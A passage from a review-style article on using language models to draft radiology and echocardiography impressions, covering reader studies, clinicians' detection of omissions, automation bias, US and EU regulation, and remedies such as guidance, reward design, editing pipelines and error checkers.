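| Words changed | 12.3 | 5.7 |

The differences in accuracy and words changed were statistically significant. The six extra seconds of editing could be due to chance (P = 0.13), as could the difference in style. The readers changed almost six words in the average impression by a fellow specialist, so much of the editing probably reflects personal preference.

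The editing times don't show whether the model saves work, because nobody timed the radiologists writing an impression from scratch. Serapio and colleagues say a fair test would require building the model into the dictation software.

The averages also combine types of case that gave different results. For acute and emergency findings, readers spent about as long on the model's impressions as on the radiologists' (10.9 and 11.6 seconds). For a mixed group that included lung scarring and nodules, they spent 23.6 seconds on the model's impressions and 9.2 on the radiologists', and changed 18.1 words in the model's and 2.5 in the radiologists'. This is consistent with drafts needing more correction when the interpretation is harder, but the group contained only nine impressions by the model and seven by radiologists.

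One of their examples closely resembles impression A. The model copied details from the findings that radiologists usually leave out, such as the size of a lymph node or the number of the image slice. It did not say whether the findings were non-specific or raised concern about metastasis, the spread of a cancer, which the referrer needed to know. The readers gave this impression the lowest style score of any the model wrote. A hospital that recorded only the style score might have mistaken the missing inference for a problem with wording.

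In the draft with the lowest accuracy, the model named the wrong pattern of lung scarring, writing "usual interstitial pneumonia" where the readers preferred "nonspecific interstitial pneumonia". The two patterns can call for different treatment, though Serapio and colleagues note that assigning them is partly subjective.

The readers caught these faults, but the study can't show how many they missed, because Serapio and colleagues did not plant any errors and the readers did not see the scans. In practice the specialist who approves an impression has usually just read the images, which should make a missing diagnosis easier to notice.

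### Whether clinicians notice what is missing

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss something only if they know beforehand what is wrong with the draft. Fox and colleagues collected published rates at which clinicians catch omissions. Biro and colleagues found that physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of them, Bedi and colleagues reported 50.4%, and Shen and colleagues reported 42% to 92% for radiologists. The studies used different kinds of documents and tasks, so the spread is weak evidence of which kind of clinician is more careful.

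In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most omissions and most factual errors, and they caught the two at about the same rate. People therefore don't seem to share the language-model judges' particular weakness with omissions.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an omission. Bedi and colleagues set thresholds for flagging faults in medical summaries and checked them against the labels of two clinicians. On a set of doctor–patient conversations, the measured loss from omissions was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. A hospital auditing its specialists' corrections could get very different results depending on who did the audit.

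Yesil (2026) describes the most recent trial in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to discharge documents either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by a language model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just seen the child can easily spot an invented statement, but a wrong expansion looks like ordinary medical text. Impression A is more like a wrong expansion, since every line in it reads normally. This comparison is an inference from one small trial, and Yesil's account gives no figure for omissions. The reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the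 final records to be seriously consequential.

Yesil sensibly concludes that counting edits does not establish safety, and this also applies to the 12.3 words that Serapio's readers changed. An impression may still lack a diagnosis after heavy editing, and one that nobody edited may have been excellent or may have gone unread.

Wrong suggestions can also mislead specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

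Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Bennett and colleagues list it among the risks of AI in echocardiography and warn that clinicians who treat the output as authoritative may stop questioning it. They want health professionals to keep responsibility for critical interpretation and the final decision.

The mammogram result doesn't apply directly to A, because Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong answer, whereas A gives no answer. A cardiologist who expects a grade might notice at once that it is missing, but one who has already written down the valve area may feel that the report covers it. None of these experiments removed a conclusion while leaving the supporting measurements in place, so it is unknown how often readers would notice a missing inference. Testing this would need only a few dozen echocardiogram reports and some willing cardiologists.

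Human reports are an imperfect baseline too. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a checker built on DeepSeek-R1 flagged 80 of 638 radiology reports (12.5%) for a mismatch between the findings and the impression or within one of them. It rated only six reports critical for any reason. The share of all flagged reports ranged from 4.8% for one radiologist to 27.5% for another. Some of the flags are surely false alarms, but they suggest that a signed report can have an impression that doesn't match its findings even when no model drafted it.

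### Harm and benefit measured so far

Most evidence on harm is clinicians' opinions about what an error might have done. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, adapted eight models to four tasks, including writing impressions from findings. Ten physicians compared the best model's summaries with those of medical experts, and judged the model's equivalent in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

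Physicians also assessed the possible harm from summaries of 27 radiology reports and 44 progress notes, and rated the experts' summaries as slightly more likely to cause harm than the models'. Human summaries, the alternative to flawed drafts, are often flawed too. But these ratings are weak evidence about impressions like A, because they covered few radiology reports and combined them with another task.

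The scoping review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* disputes a study's claim that models outperform experts, citing problems with the study's design and evaluation. It also argues that a summary has to suit its reader and purpose, which matters here because an impression that physicians prefer when comparing texts may still not help a general practitioner decide whether to order a test. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such research, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summarisation had analysed the risks to patients.

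Kornblith (2025) reports harm ratings for different documents, GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits. Of these summaries, 47% omitted clinically relevant information and 42% contained a hallucination. Errors averaged 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

Low averages like that are reassuring about the typical error, but a missed diagnosis of severe stenosis would be one of the rare errors near the top of the scale, and a study of 100 visits would contain few or none of them. The omissions in the emergency summaries were also mostly from the patient's history and the physical examination, where the missing material is a stated fact that requires no inference.

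*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments, mostly positive, from ten physicians who used AI summaries of patients' charts in their own work. When the physicians did report inaccuracies, they mentioned missing and confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis as severe, which would lead a referrer to overestimate the disease and perhaps propose an operation that the patient didn't need.

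Some of the best results for AI drafting come from systems that write the whole report from the images rather than summarise an existing one. The published comparisons with radiologists shown here come from *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* and from the maker of a product called First Read.

<br>

In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each original report and each draft written by a model called MAIRA-X. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a comparison in which independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read.

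| System | What the researchers compared | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X, chest X-ray | The model's draft and the radiologist's original | Reports with a faulty sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| First Read, CT | Radiologists with and without a draft | Clinically significant discrepancies | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| First Read, chest X-ray | Radiologists with and without a draft | Clinically significant discrepancies | 3.3% | 4.8% |

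MAIRA-X's drafts were about as good as the radiologists' reports, since the margins of error overlap. With First Read, there were 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-rays. Aidoc, which makes First Read, reported these results and calls them preliminary. If Aidoc did not assign the cases at random, differences between the radiologists or their cases could explain part of the gap.

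These systems read the images, so they may point out a nodule that the radiologist overlooked. An impression drafter can't do this because it reads only the findings. The First Read results are therefore good evidence that some AI drafts reduce errors, but very little evidence about drafting an impression from finished findings.

### When the patient reads the report first

Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* showing that patients now view 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does. Some of them ask a chatbot to explain the report.

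A patient who pasted only impression A into a chatbot would give it the same incomplete account that misled the general practitioner. Pasting in the whole report would work better. ChatGPT apparently handled a very similar fictional patient correctly when given all the measurements, so a patient with the full report might learn of a possible severe stenosis that the referrer had missed.

Hospitals could also send patients their own explanation of the results. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes plain-language echocardiography reports, described in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*. The model, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives the patient's history, current diagnosis, earlier echocardiogram and new findings. It explains the results, compares them with the earlier scan and answers questions the patient is likely to have.

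Two clinicians first scored reports for 60 past patients. The reports averaged 18.15 out of 20. Data accuracy averaged 4.82 out of 5, and the recommendations, which went furthest beyond the findings, scored lowest at 3.92.

In one of the 60 reports, the model wrongly inferred from an isolated abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. Such an abnormality often needs no treatment on its own. This is the opposite of the failure in A, because the model made an unsupported inference. Sun and colleagues responded by adding explicit prohibitions to the prompt. One error in 60 is a low rate, but with so few reports the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

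They then gave the reports, each checked by a clinician, to 100 patients with heart failure or a recent or past heart attack. The patients filled in a six-question anxiety scale that runs from 6 to 24. Their average score was 8.38 after the scan, 20.14 after they received the conventional report and 12.78 after they read the plain-language version, which was still well above the first score.

The study had no control group, and every patient read the conventional report first. Some of the later fall in anxiety may reflect the initial shock wearing off, or patients' expectation that the new report would help. The standard deviation of the scores after the scan was also only 0.49, which with whole-number scores means that practically every patient scored 8 or 9. People's ratings of their own anxiety rarely agree that closely, so the size of the effect deserves some skepticism.

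Sun and colleagues did not test what happens when the source report lacks a diagnosis. Their tool reads the findings and the patient's history, so it could in principle supply one. The patient would then learn of a possible severe stenosis from a program before any doctor had considered it. This might frighten the patient, but it could also prompt a useful phone call.

### How regulators treat an added inference

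In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from that category, including programs that transfer, store, convert or display test results and clinicians' findings about them, unless the maker intends the program to interpret or analyse this information. A program that only copied sentences from the findings could reasonably claim this exemption, although choosing which sentences to copy takes some judgement.

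A program that names a diagnosis interprets the findings, so its maker would need a different exemption, the one for clinical decision support. That exemption has four conditions:

- The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
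- The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

Adding an inference therefore changes a product's legal position in the United States but doesn't necessarily make the product a device. If software drafted Impression C from written findings, it would fit the conditions fairly well, because it offers a possible diagnosis and two ways to check it, and a cardiologist can compare the stated measurements with the guideline. A product that wrote "severe aortic stenosis" with no explanation would fit them less well.

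In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, instead of a list of options, as outside the exemption. In a January 2026 revision, the agency said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This makes it easier to sell a tool that drafts a definite conclusion.

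The decision-support exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a tool like the one Sun and colleagues built would not qualify if it sent its own inferences straight to patients. The pacemaker error illustrates why this distinction matters.

First Read analyses images, so it fails the first condition and needs the FDA's authorisation as a device. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the agency gave First Read's chest X-ray function a "breakthrough" designation in June 2026. The function drafts preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product. First Read was still investigational when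 Aidoc announced its results at the end of November.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Its Medical Device Regulation counts software as a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. EU guidance excludes programs that only store, transmit or search for data. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa and must be assessed by an independent body. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

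A tool that suggested severe aortic stenosis could well be put in one of the higher risk classes, because the diagnosis often leads to a valve replacement. A tool that only condensed the findings would be harder to classify. Its maker could argue that it has no diagnostic purpose, but a regulator could answer that referrers use impressions to make such treatment decisions. The European Commission proposed loosening the software rule in December 2025, so the classes may change.

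In both systems, a company that describes its product as a summariser and trains it not to draw conclusions is more likely to avoid regulatory review than one whose product suggests a diagnosis and shows the measurements behind it. Impression A is the kind of text the summariser would produce.

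## Ways to get the inference without invented content

A model that writes impression A needs to interpret the findings more, but pushing it too hard produces D. Of 100 patients whose findings match the constructed echocardiogram, between 5 and 35 have a pseudo-severe valve, and a model that always wrote "severe aortic stenosis" would be wrong about them. A model that never mentioned stenosis would leave all 100 without the test that distinguishes truly severe from pseudo-severe stenosis. "Possible severe stenosis", with a suggestion to test further, is appropriate for all of them. A remedy therefore has to make a model draw the conclusion more often without stating it too firmly.

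Researchers have mostly worked on related problems, such as choosing the right findings or removing invented statements. Their methods may still help, though their experiments rarely test whether an impression contains a conclusion supported by the findings but not written in them.

### Guidance that marks what to include

Guidance is an extra input that marks which parts of the findings matter. In the system that Trienes and colleagues adapted, the guidance is a set of sentences from the findings, which the model attends to before the whole section. In training, the ideal selector, which has access to the reference impression, chooses these sentences. For a new patient, BertExt estimates the probability that each sentence belongs in the impression, and the most probable sentences become the guidance.

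When guided by one sentence for every report, the model did worse than an unguided one, probably because one sentence is too few for 46% of the MIMIC-CXR reports. Trienes and colleagues therefore let the number vary. One version used a classifier to predict how many sentences a report needs, from zero to three. Another kept every sentence whose probability exceeded a threshold.

| System | ROUGE-1, MIMIC-CXR | Observation score, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-1, OpenI | Observation score, OpenI |
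|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 48.4 | 47.3 | 62.0 | 39.3 |
| Always one sentence | 46.3 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 40.0 |
| Number predicted by a classifier | 49.4 | 50.6 | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| Number set by a threshold | 49.9 | 49.0 | 62.2 | 40.4 |

These gains are small and came mainly from longer impressions. In the error review, the threshold version omitted findings or interpretations in fewer impressions than the unguided model did, but it added them in more impressions.

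In one of their examples, the findings for a heart surgery patient described a lung abnormality "suggestive of a state of very mild congestion" and said that a pleural effusion had resolved. The radiologist's impression mentioned both. The unguided model mentioned only the congestion, while the model with variable guidance included the effusion. Both conclusions were already in the findings, so guidance improved the model's selection of content.

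Guidance made of extracted sentences can't supply a diagnosis that none of the sentences contains. The way the selector chooses its training examples makes this worse. Suppose the cardiologist's impression for the constructed patient is "Possible severe low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis. Suggest dobutamine stress echocardiography." If each hyphenated term counts as one word, the impression shares only "aortic" with the findings. The selector would mark "Aortic valve area 0.8 cm²", the shorter of the two sentences containing that word, and stop, because any further sentence would lower the ROUGE score. It would not mark the gradient, the ejection fraction or the stroke volume index, although the diagnosis depends on all of them.

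### Rules and reasoning models that supply the grade

A fixed rule can add a conclusion that the source report doesn't state. *Diagnosis extraction from unstructured Dutch echocardiogram reports* (2024) uses one to grade pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. Up to 5 mm of fluid is normal, 5 to 10 mm mild, 10 to 20 mm moderate and 20 mm or more severe. If a report mentions an effusion without a size, the rule gives "unknown severity" instead of a guess. The researchers used the rule to label existing reports, but a drafting program could use it to write "moderate" beside "12 mm".

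The aortic valve needs a more careful rule, because the constructed patient's gradient and valve area indicate different severity grades. A program would have to check all four criteria in the European guideline and, if they are met, write "possible", because meeting them does not confirm severity. It would also have to interpret the word "low", since the findings give no number for the stroke volume index.

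The program could pass its result to the summariser as guidance, giving the model the sentence that extraction cannot provide. No study appears to have tested this on echocardiogram impressions. The approach is attractive because a cardiologist can check a rule in seconds, but the rules cover only the combinations that someone anticipated.

Reasoning models are more flexible. The brain MRI benchmark, on which DeepSeek-R1 got 87.1% of reports right, remains the best evidence that they can infer diagnoses from written findings. Smaller models may need to look up reference material. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested a method that searches for it in several steps before answering. On 104 radiology questions, the method raised the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 55% to 71% and that of Mistral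 Large from 72% to 81%. Models with more than 200 billion parameters gained less than two points. The models a hospital could most easily run itself therefore gained a lot. However, answering a question that asks for a diagnosis is easier than deciding to include one in an impression.

The echocardiography work is less direct because *EchoAlign* (2026) grades severity from the ultrasound images, not from a findings section. Its average agreement with the reference grades was 0.47 on one test set and 0.56 on another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grading from written measurements should be easier because the cut-offs are published.

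*EchoSonar-R* (2026) presents a model that writes out its reasoning before classifying disease or writing a report. Its scoring guide includes a criterion for whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, which gives full marks only if every finding in the reasoning appears in the answer. This would penalise a model that inferred aortic stenosis in its reasoning but left it out of its answer, but not a model that never considered stenosis.

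### Rewards for correct facts

Reinforcement learning scores a whole impression rather than one word at a time, as ordinary fine-tuning does, so a developer can reward something other than matching the next word. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, were the first to use it to reward factual correctness in radiology impressions.

They started with the 2018 pointer-generator network, already trained in the ordinary way. For each report, the network wrote one impression by drawing words at random according to its probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. If the random impression earned the higher reward, training made its words more probable, and if it earned less, training made them less probable. The reward was a weighted sum of the ROUGE-L score and a factual score:

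s = (number of clinical variables on which the two impressions agree) / (number of variables)

Zhang and colleagues used a rule-based program to extract each variable, such as the presence of pneumothorax, from the generated impression and from the radiologist's. They kept the ordinary loss as part of the training objective so that the text stayed readable.

| Training | ROUGE-L, Stanford | Factual F1, Stanford | Factual F1, Rhode Island |
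|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| With factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 75.4 |
| With both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 74.8 |

Rewarding word overlap alone produced most of the gain in factual F1, so scoring whole impressions seems to have mattered more than scoring facts. The network also used fewer stock phrases. "No significant interval change" appeared in 34% of the baseline's impressions, 24% of the network's after training with both rewards, and 17% of the radiologists'. Two radiologists compared impressions for 50 reports and, on correctness and completeness, ranked the new model above the baseline 31% of the time and below it 14% of the time.

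The evidence on inference is weaker. In one example, the baseline wrote only "no significant interval change" for a patient with fluid in the lungs. The new model reported the fluid and added that some opacities "may represent infection versus atelectasis", but the radiologist had already written those words in the findings. The results for single conditions also suggest that the model improved less where inference was needed. F1 rose by 13.4 points for pneumothorax and 12.5 for edema, which radiologists can often see directly, but by only 0.2 for pneumonia, which they usually have to infer from an opacity and the patient's symptoms. Zhang and colleagues warn that gains for single conditions varied a lot between training runs, so the pneumonia figure could be due to chance.

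This reward compares the generated impression with the radiologist's and doesn't use the findings, so a diagnosis that the findings don't state gets full credit if the radiologist made it. That is good for C, and the reward also penalises a missing diagnosis as heavily as a false one. But it encourages guessing. Suppose cardiologists name severe stenosis in six of every ten impressions for patients like the constructed one. A model that always named it would match six of them, compared with four for a model that never did. Zhang and colleagues also concentrated on errors that flip a condition between present and absent, so using the word "possible" would add little or nothing to the reward.

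*FactReranker* (2023) applies a similar idea after training. The summariser writes several impressions, and a second program predicts which facts the specialist would include and picks the impression that best matches them. This could help when a model gives a diagnosis a high total probability but splits it among many wordings, provided that at least one impression contains the diagnosis.

Recent work on models that write reports from images has tried many more rewards, and the choice of reward strongly affects what improves. *SDR* (2026) compared several on the impressions of chest X-ray reports, averaging over five training runs. For one two-billion-parameter model, one reward raised F1 for common chest observations from 0.755 to 0.778 but lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.224 to 0.160. The choice of reward also matters when a model is trained to reason first. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic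 Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) rewards the model for formatting its reasoning correctly and for matching the wording of the reference report, so it doesn't reward sound reasoning in itself.

### Rewarding agreement between the two sections

In *RadHiera*, Du, Yang and Li (2025) added a reward that compares the impression with the findings, both of which their model writes from an image. A classifier lists the conditions named in each section, and the reward is 1 if every condition in the impression also appears in the findings and 0 otherwise. By itself, this reward would favour A, because an impression that copied one observation would earn 1, as would an empty one. C and D would both earn 0 because they name a stenosis that the findings don't name.

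Du and colleagues offset this with a second reward based on the reference impression. It adds a weight for each condition the model correctly names and subtracts the weight for each one the model misses or wrongly adds. Dangerous conditions have larger weights. Suppose severe stenosis has a hypothetical weight of 3 and a weak ventricle a weight of 1. Suppose also that the cardiologist's impression names both, and that the classifier treats a possible stenosis as present.

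| Impression | Match with the reference | Agreement with the findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied observations | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | −1 |
| C: possible diagnosis | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D: confirmed diagnosis | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

C scores highest, as intended. But the training method raises the probability of every candidate that scores above the group's average, which is about 1.7 here, so D would become more probable too. D scores lower than C only because it leaves out the ventricle, not because it says "confirmed". If the cardiologist had left out the stenosis, A would score 2 and C −2, and the same training would teach the model to copy.

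On MIMIC-CXR, the full set of rewards raised the share of reports whose sections agreed from 0.747 to 0.851, and the F1 for conditions named in the impression from 0.332 to 0.394. Du and colleagues then removed the rewards one at a time. F1 was 0.359 without the agreement reward and 0.368 without the reward for matching the reference. With neither reward, it was also 0.368. The two rewards apparently improve F1 only when used together, though the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error.

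Their test on carotid ultrasound, which examines the arteries of the neck, is closer to echocardiography. Their model's F1 for stenosis, plaque and wall thickening in the impression was 0.519, against 0.469 for the best competing model. This score measures whether the model named the right conditions, so it is a closer measure of inference than word overlap. However, a model that writes its own findings can satisfy the agreement reward by putting the diagnosis in both sections, which a summariser working from a cardiologist's finished findings can't do.

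### Removing unsupported statements and restoring missing ones

Some developers leave the summariser alone and edit its output. Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *uMedSum*, built a pipeline with three stages:

1. A language model writes a first summary.
2. A program splits the summary into sentences, and a classifier estimates how likely it is that the source supports each one. The program keeps well-supported sentences, deletes badly supported ones and splits doubtful ones into single facts, which it checks again.
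3. The program picks out the source's key sentences, measures how well the summary covers each one, and copies in any that it covers poorly.

The pipeline improved faithfulness and coverage scores by an average of 11.8% over an earlier GPT-4 method. On radiology reports with the best GPT-4 set-up, it raised the share of supported content from 0.83 to 0.88 on one measure, but ROUGE-L against the radiologists' impressions fell from 0.32 to 0.25. ROUGE-L may have fallen because the pipeline deleted conclusions that radiologists draw, but the copied sentences could also have lowered it by making the summaries longer.

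Two orthopaedic surgeons judged summaries without knowing which method had produced them. In difficult cases, where a summary had invented or missing information, they preferred the pipeline's version 46% of the time and the earlier method's 8%. The full set of percentages (46, 8, 23, 15 and 8) matches what 13 cases would give, so the preference may rest on six cases against one.

This pipeline would make C worse. The classifier would probably find no support in the findings for C's "Possible severe low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis" or for its suggested tests, and the program would delete both. The third stage might then copy in "Mean gradient 26 mmHg", but it could not restore the diagnosis because it adds only sentences from the source. The result would be a more complete version of A, with every measurement and no diagnosis.

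One of Nagar and colleagues' examples shows a related failure. A chest X-ray report described a small pneumothorax and a feeding tube that staff needed to push further in. The first summary omitted the tube problem, wrongly stated that there was no pneumothorax and included an invented conversation with the house staff. The second stage rightly deleted the false statement and the invented conversation, leaving "Left basilar atelectasis." The third stage restored nothing, although it had listed the misplaced tube among the key sentences. Nagar and colleagues suggest restoring more when the second stage has deleted a lot.

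### Links to the source, and withholding weak statements

A gentler approach is to flag doubtful statements for a clinician. ClinTrace, the method in *From Attribution to Abstention*, does this with the attention weights a model already computes as it writes. For each word of the summary, it averages the weights over all layers and heads, then adds them up for each source sentence. It treats the sentence with the largest total as the word's source and uses that total as the word's score. It then combines the word scores in each generated sentence into a "groundedness" score and marks the lowest-scoring sentences for review.

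The links were accurate on chest X-ray reports, matching those chosen by a judge model with an F1 of 92 for one summariser and 97 for another. The groundedness scores were useful only for the medically fine-tuned model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of its 3,000 statements raised the faithful share from 61.7% to 72.6%. These figures imply that the 600 withheld statements included about 490 unfaithful and 110 faithful ones, and that about 660 unfaithful statements remained. For the general model, Qwen3-8B, a simple comparison of meaning detected unfaithful statements better than the groundedness scores did (0.697 against 0.586, where 0.5 is chance).

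Neither result is strong evidence about inference. The judge counted a sentence as unfaithful if it contained any information not in the source, so it would have counted a correct diagnosis as a hallucination if the source didn't state it. It even marked the bare heading "IMPRESSION:" as unsupported.

The score itself is also biased against conclusions that depend on several findings. Suppose each word of a copied sentence places 2% of its attention on the findings, all on one sentence, which gives a score of 0.020. If each word of a diagnosis also places 2% on the findings but divides it equally among four measurements, the diagnosis scores only 0.005. ClinTrace would therefore probably flag C's diagnosis, though a cardiologist who saw the flag could still accept it. A hospital that hid flagged statements would lose the diagnosis.

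### Checking the impression against the findings

A separate checker can compare the finished sections. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, trained one on about 24,500 cancer reports from Oxford. Few reports come with labelled errors, so they created their own by changing only the conclusion. They swapped left and right, changed the site or severity, replaced a conclusion describing disease with one reporting none (or the reverse), or substituted another patient's conclusion.

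On 11,500 test reports, a model with only 15 million parameters reached 94.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and sound reports) and wrongly flagged 5.8% of sound reports. The best prompted general model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached 84.0%, and fine-tuning raised it to 94.4%. This is strong evidence that a hospital can run a good checker cheaply. The best small model did less well on real errors. Of the seven test reports that were later corrected, it caught the four that confused left and right but missed two with typing errors and one with a missing "no".

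None of the five error types is a missing inference, and Warr and colleagues treated every original conclusion as consistent with its findings. Any conclusion that listed uptake values and drew no inference from them would therefore have trained the checker to accept such conclusions. But most original conclusions presumably contain some interpretation, so a checker trained on them should also learn to accept ordinary inferences, which a strict sentence-by-sentence check would not.

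*Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a similar proofreader for chest X-ray reports. It checks for errors in negation, left and right, change over time, and transcription. The proofreader and GPT-4 both flagged the same type of error in 606 of 55,339 real reports. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these and agreed that 99 contained the error. The proofreader checks whether a stated change over time, which is a kind of inference, is correct, but it doesn't check whether one is missing.

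False alarms are the main practical problem in checking reports for errors, because signed reports contain few obvious ones. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reduced false alarms by splitting the check into three passes. A small model extracts the findings and impression, a reasoning model lists possible errors, and the same reasoning model then re-examines each one. On 1,000 reports, half X-ray or ultrasound and half CT or MRI, precision (the share of flagged reports with a real error) rose from 6.3% with a single prompt to 15.9% with three passes. Reviewers had to read 88 flagged reports instead of about 190, while the number of real errors found was nearly unchanged, at 14 instead of 12.

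The last step achieves this partly through its instructions, which do not count "disagreements about what should be included in the Impression or Findings" as errors. This rule is sensible for proofreading, since radiologists do disagree about what to include, but it also means the checker would pass A. It might even pass D, because nothing in the findings explicitly contradicts a planned valve replacement.

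A checker for missing inferences would have to work out the diagnosis itself and then look for it in the impression. For the first step, it could use the form of question in *ASCENT* (2026), where a model receives the patient's information and the physician's reasoning so far. The model must name a disorder to suspect, neither too specific nor too vague, and give a short reason.

A rough calculation suggests that such a checker could be practical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 model-written drafts lack a diagnosis (an invented rate) and the checker names the right diagnoses 87% of the time, as DeepSeek-R1 did on brain MRI. It would catch about 87 of the 100 and wrongly flag up to 116 of the other 900, so at least 43% of its alerts would be right. That is higher than 15.9% only because the assumed fault is much more common than errors in signed reports. The checker would do worse on uncertain diagnoses,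 which the brain MRI benchmark excluded.

### Marking inferred statements

Most of these tools get C wrong because they apply one standard to every sentence. A copied measurement should match the findings exactly, while a diagnosis should follow from them with the help of accepted medical knowledge. Ding and colleagues called this kind of inference "out-dependent". A drafting program could label each statement by kind and show what supports it.

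| Statement in the draft | Kind | Support shown to the cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Calcified aortic valve, area 0.8 cm² | Stated | The first two sentences of the findings |
| Possible severe low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis | Inferred | Valve area, gradient, ejection fraction, stroke volume index and the European criteria |
| Suggest stress echocardiography or CT calcium scoring | Advice | The possible diagnosis, with severity unconfirmed |

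A program could then check stated items with a strict classifier like the one in uMedSum. For inferred items, it could confirm that the findings contain each cited measurement and that the measurements meet the cited criteria. D would fail both checks because no cited test confirms the severity and no sentence mentions an operation.

Asking the model for its sources is a poor way to get the links. *From Attribution to Abstention* tried this on chest X-ray reports, and the models' own citations scored 28.5 and 32.6 out of 100, barely above random choice (27.3 and 28.0). Those models had seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may cite better. Links based on attention were far more accurate, but when a diagnosis draws on four sentences, its attention might be too divided for any of them to get a link. Checking cited measurements with ordinary code avoids both problems where a published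 rule exists.

No study appears to have tested such labels on generated impressions. They might help most with A, whose inferred row would be empty. A cardiologist may notice an empty row more readily than a missing sentence. The row would need to allow "none", however, because a model that had to fill it for every patient would sometimes invent a conclusion, as the patient-report tool did when it proposed a pacemaker.
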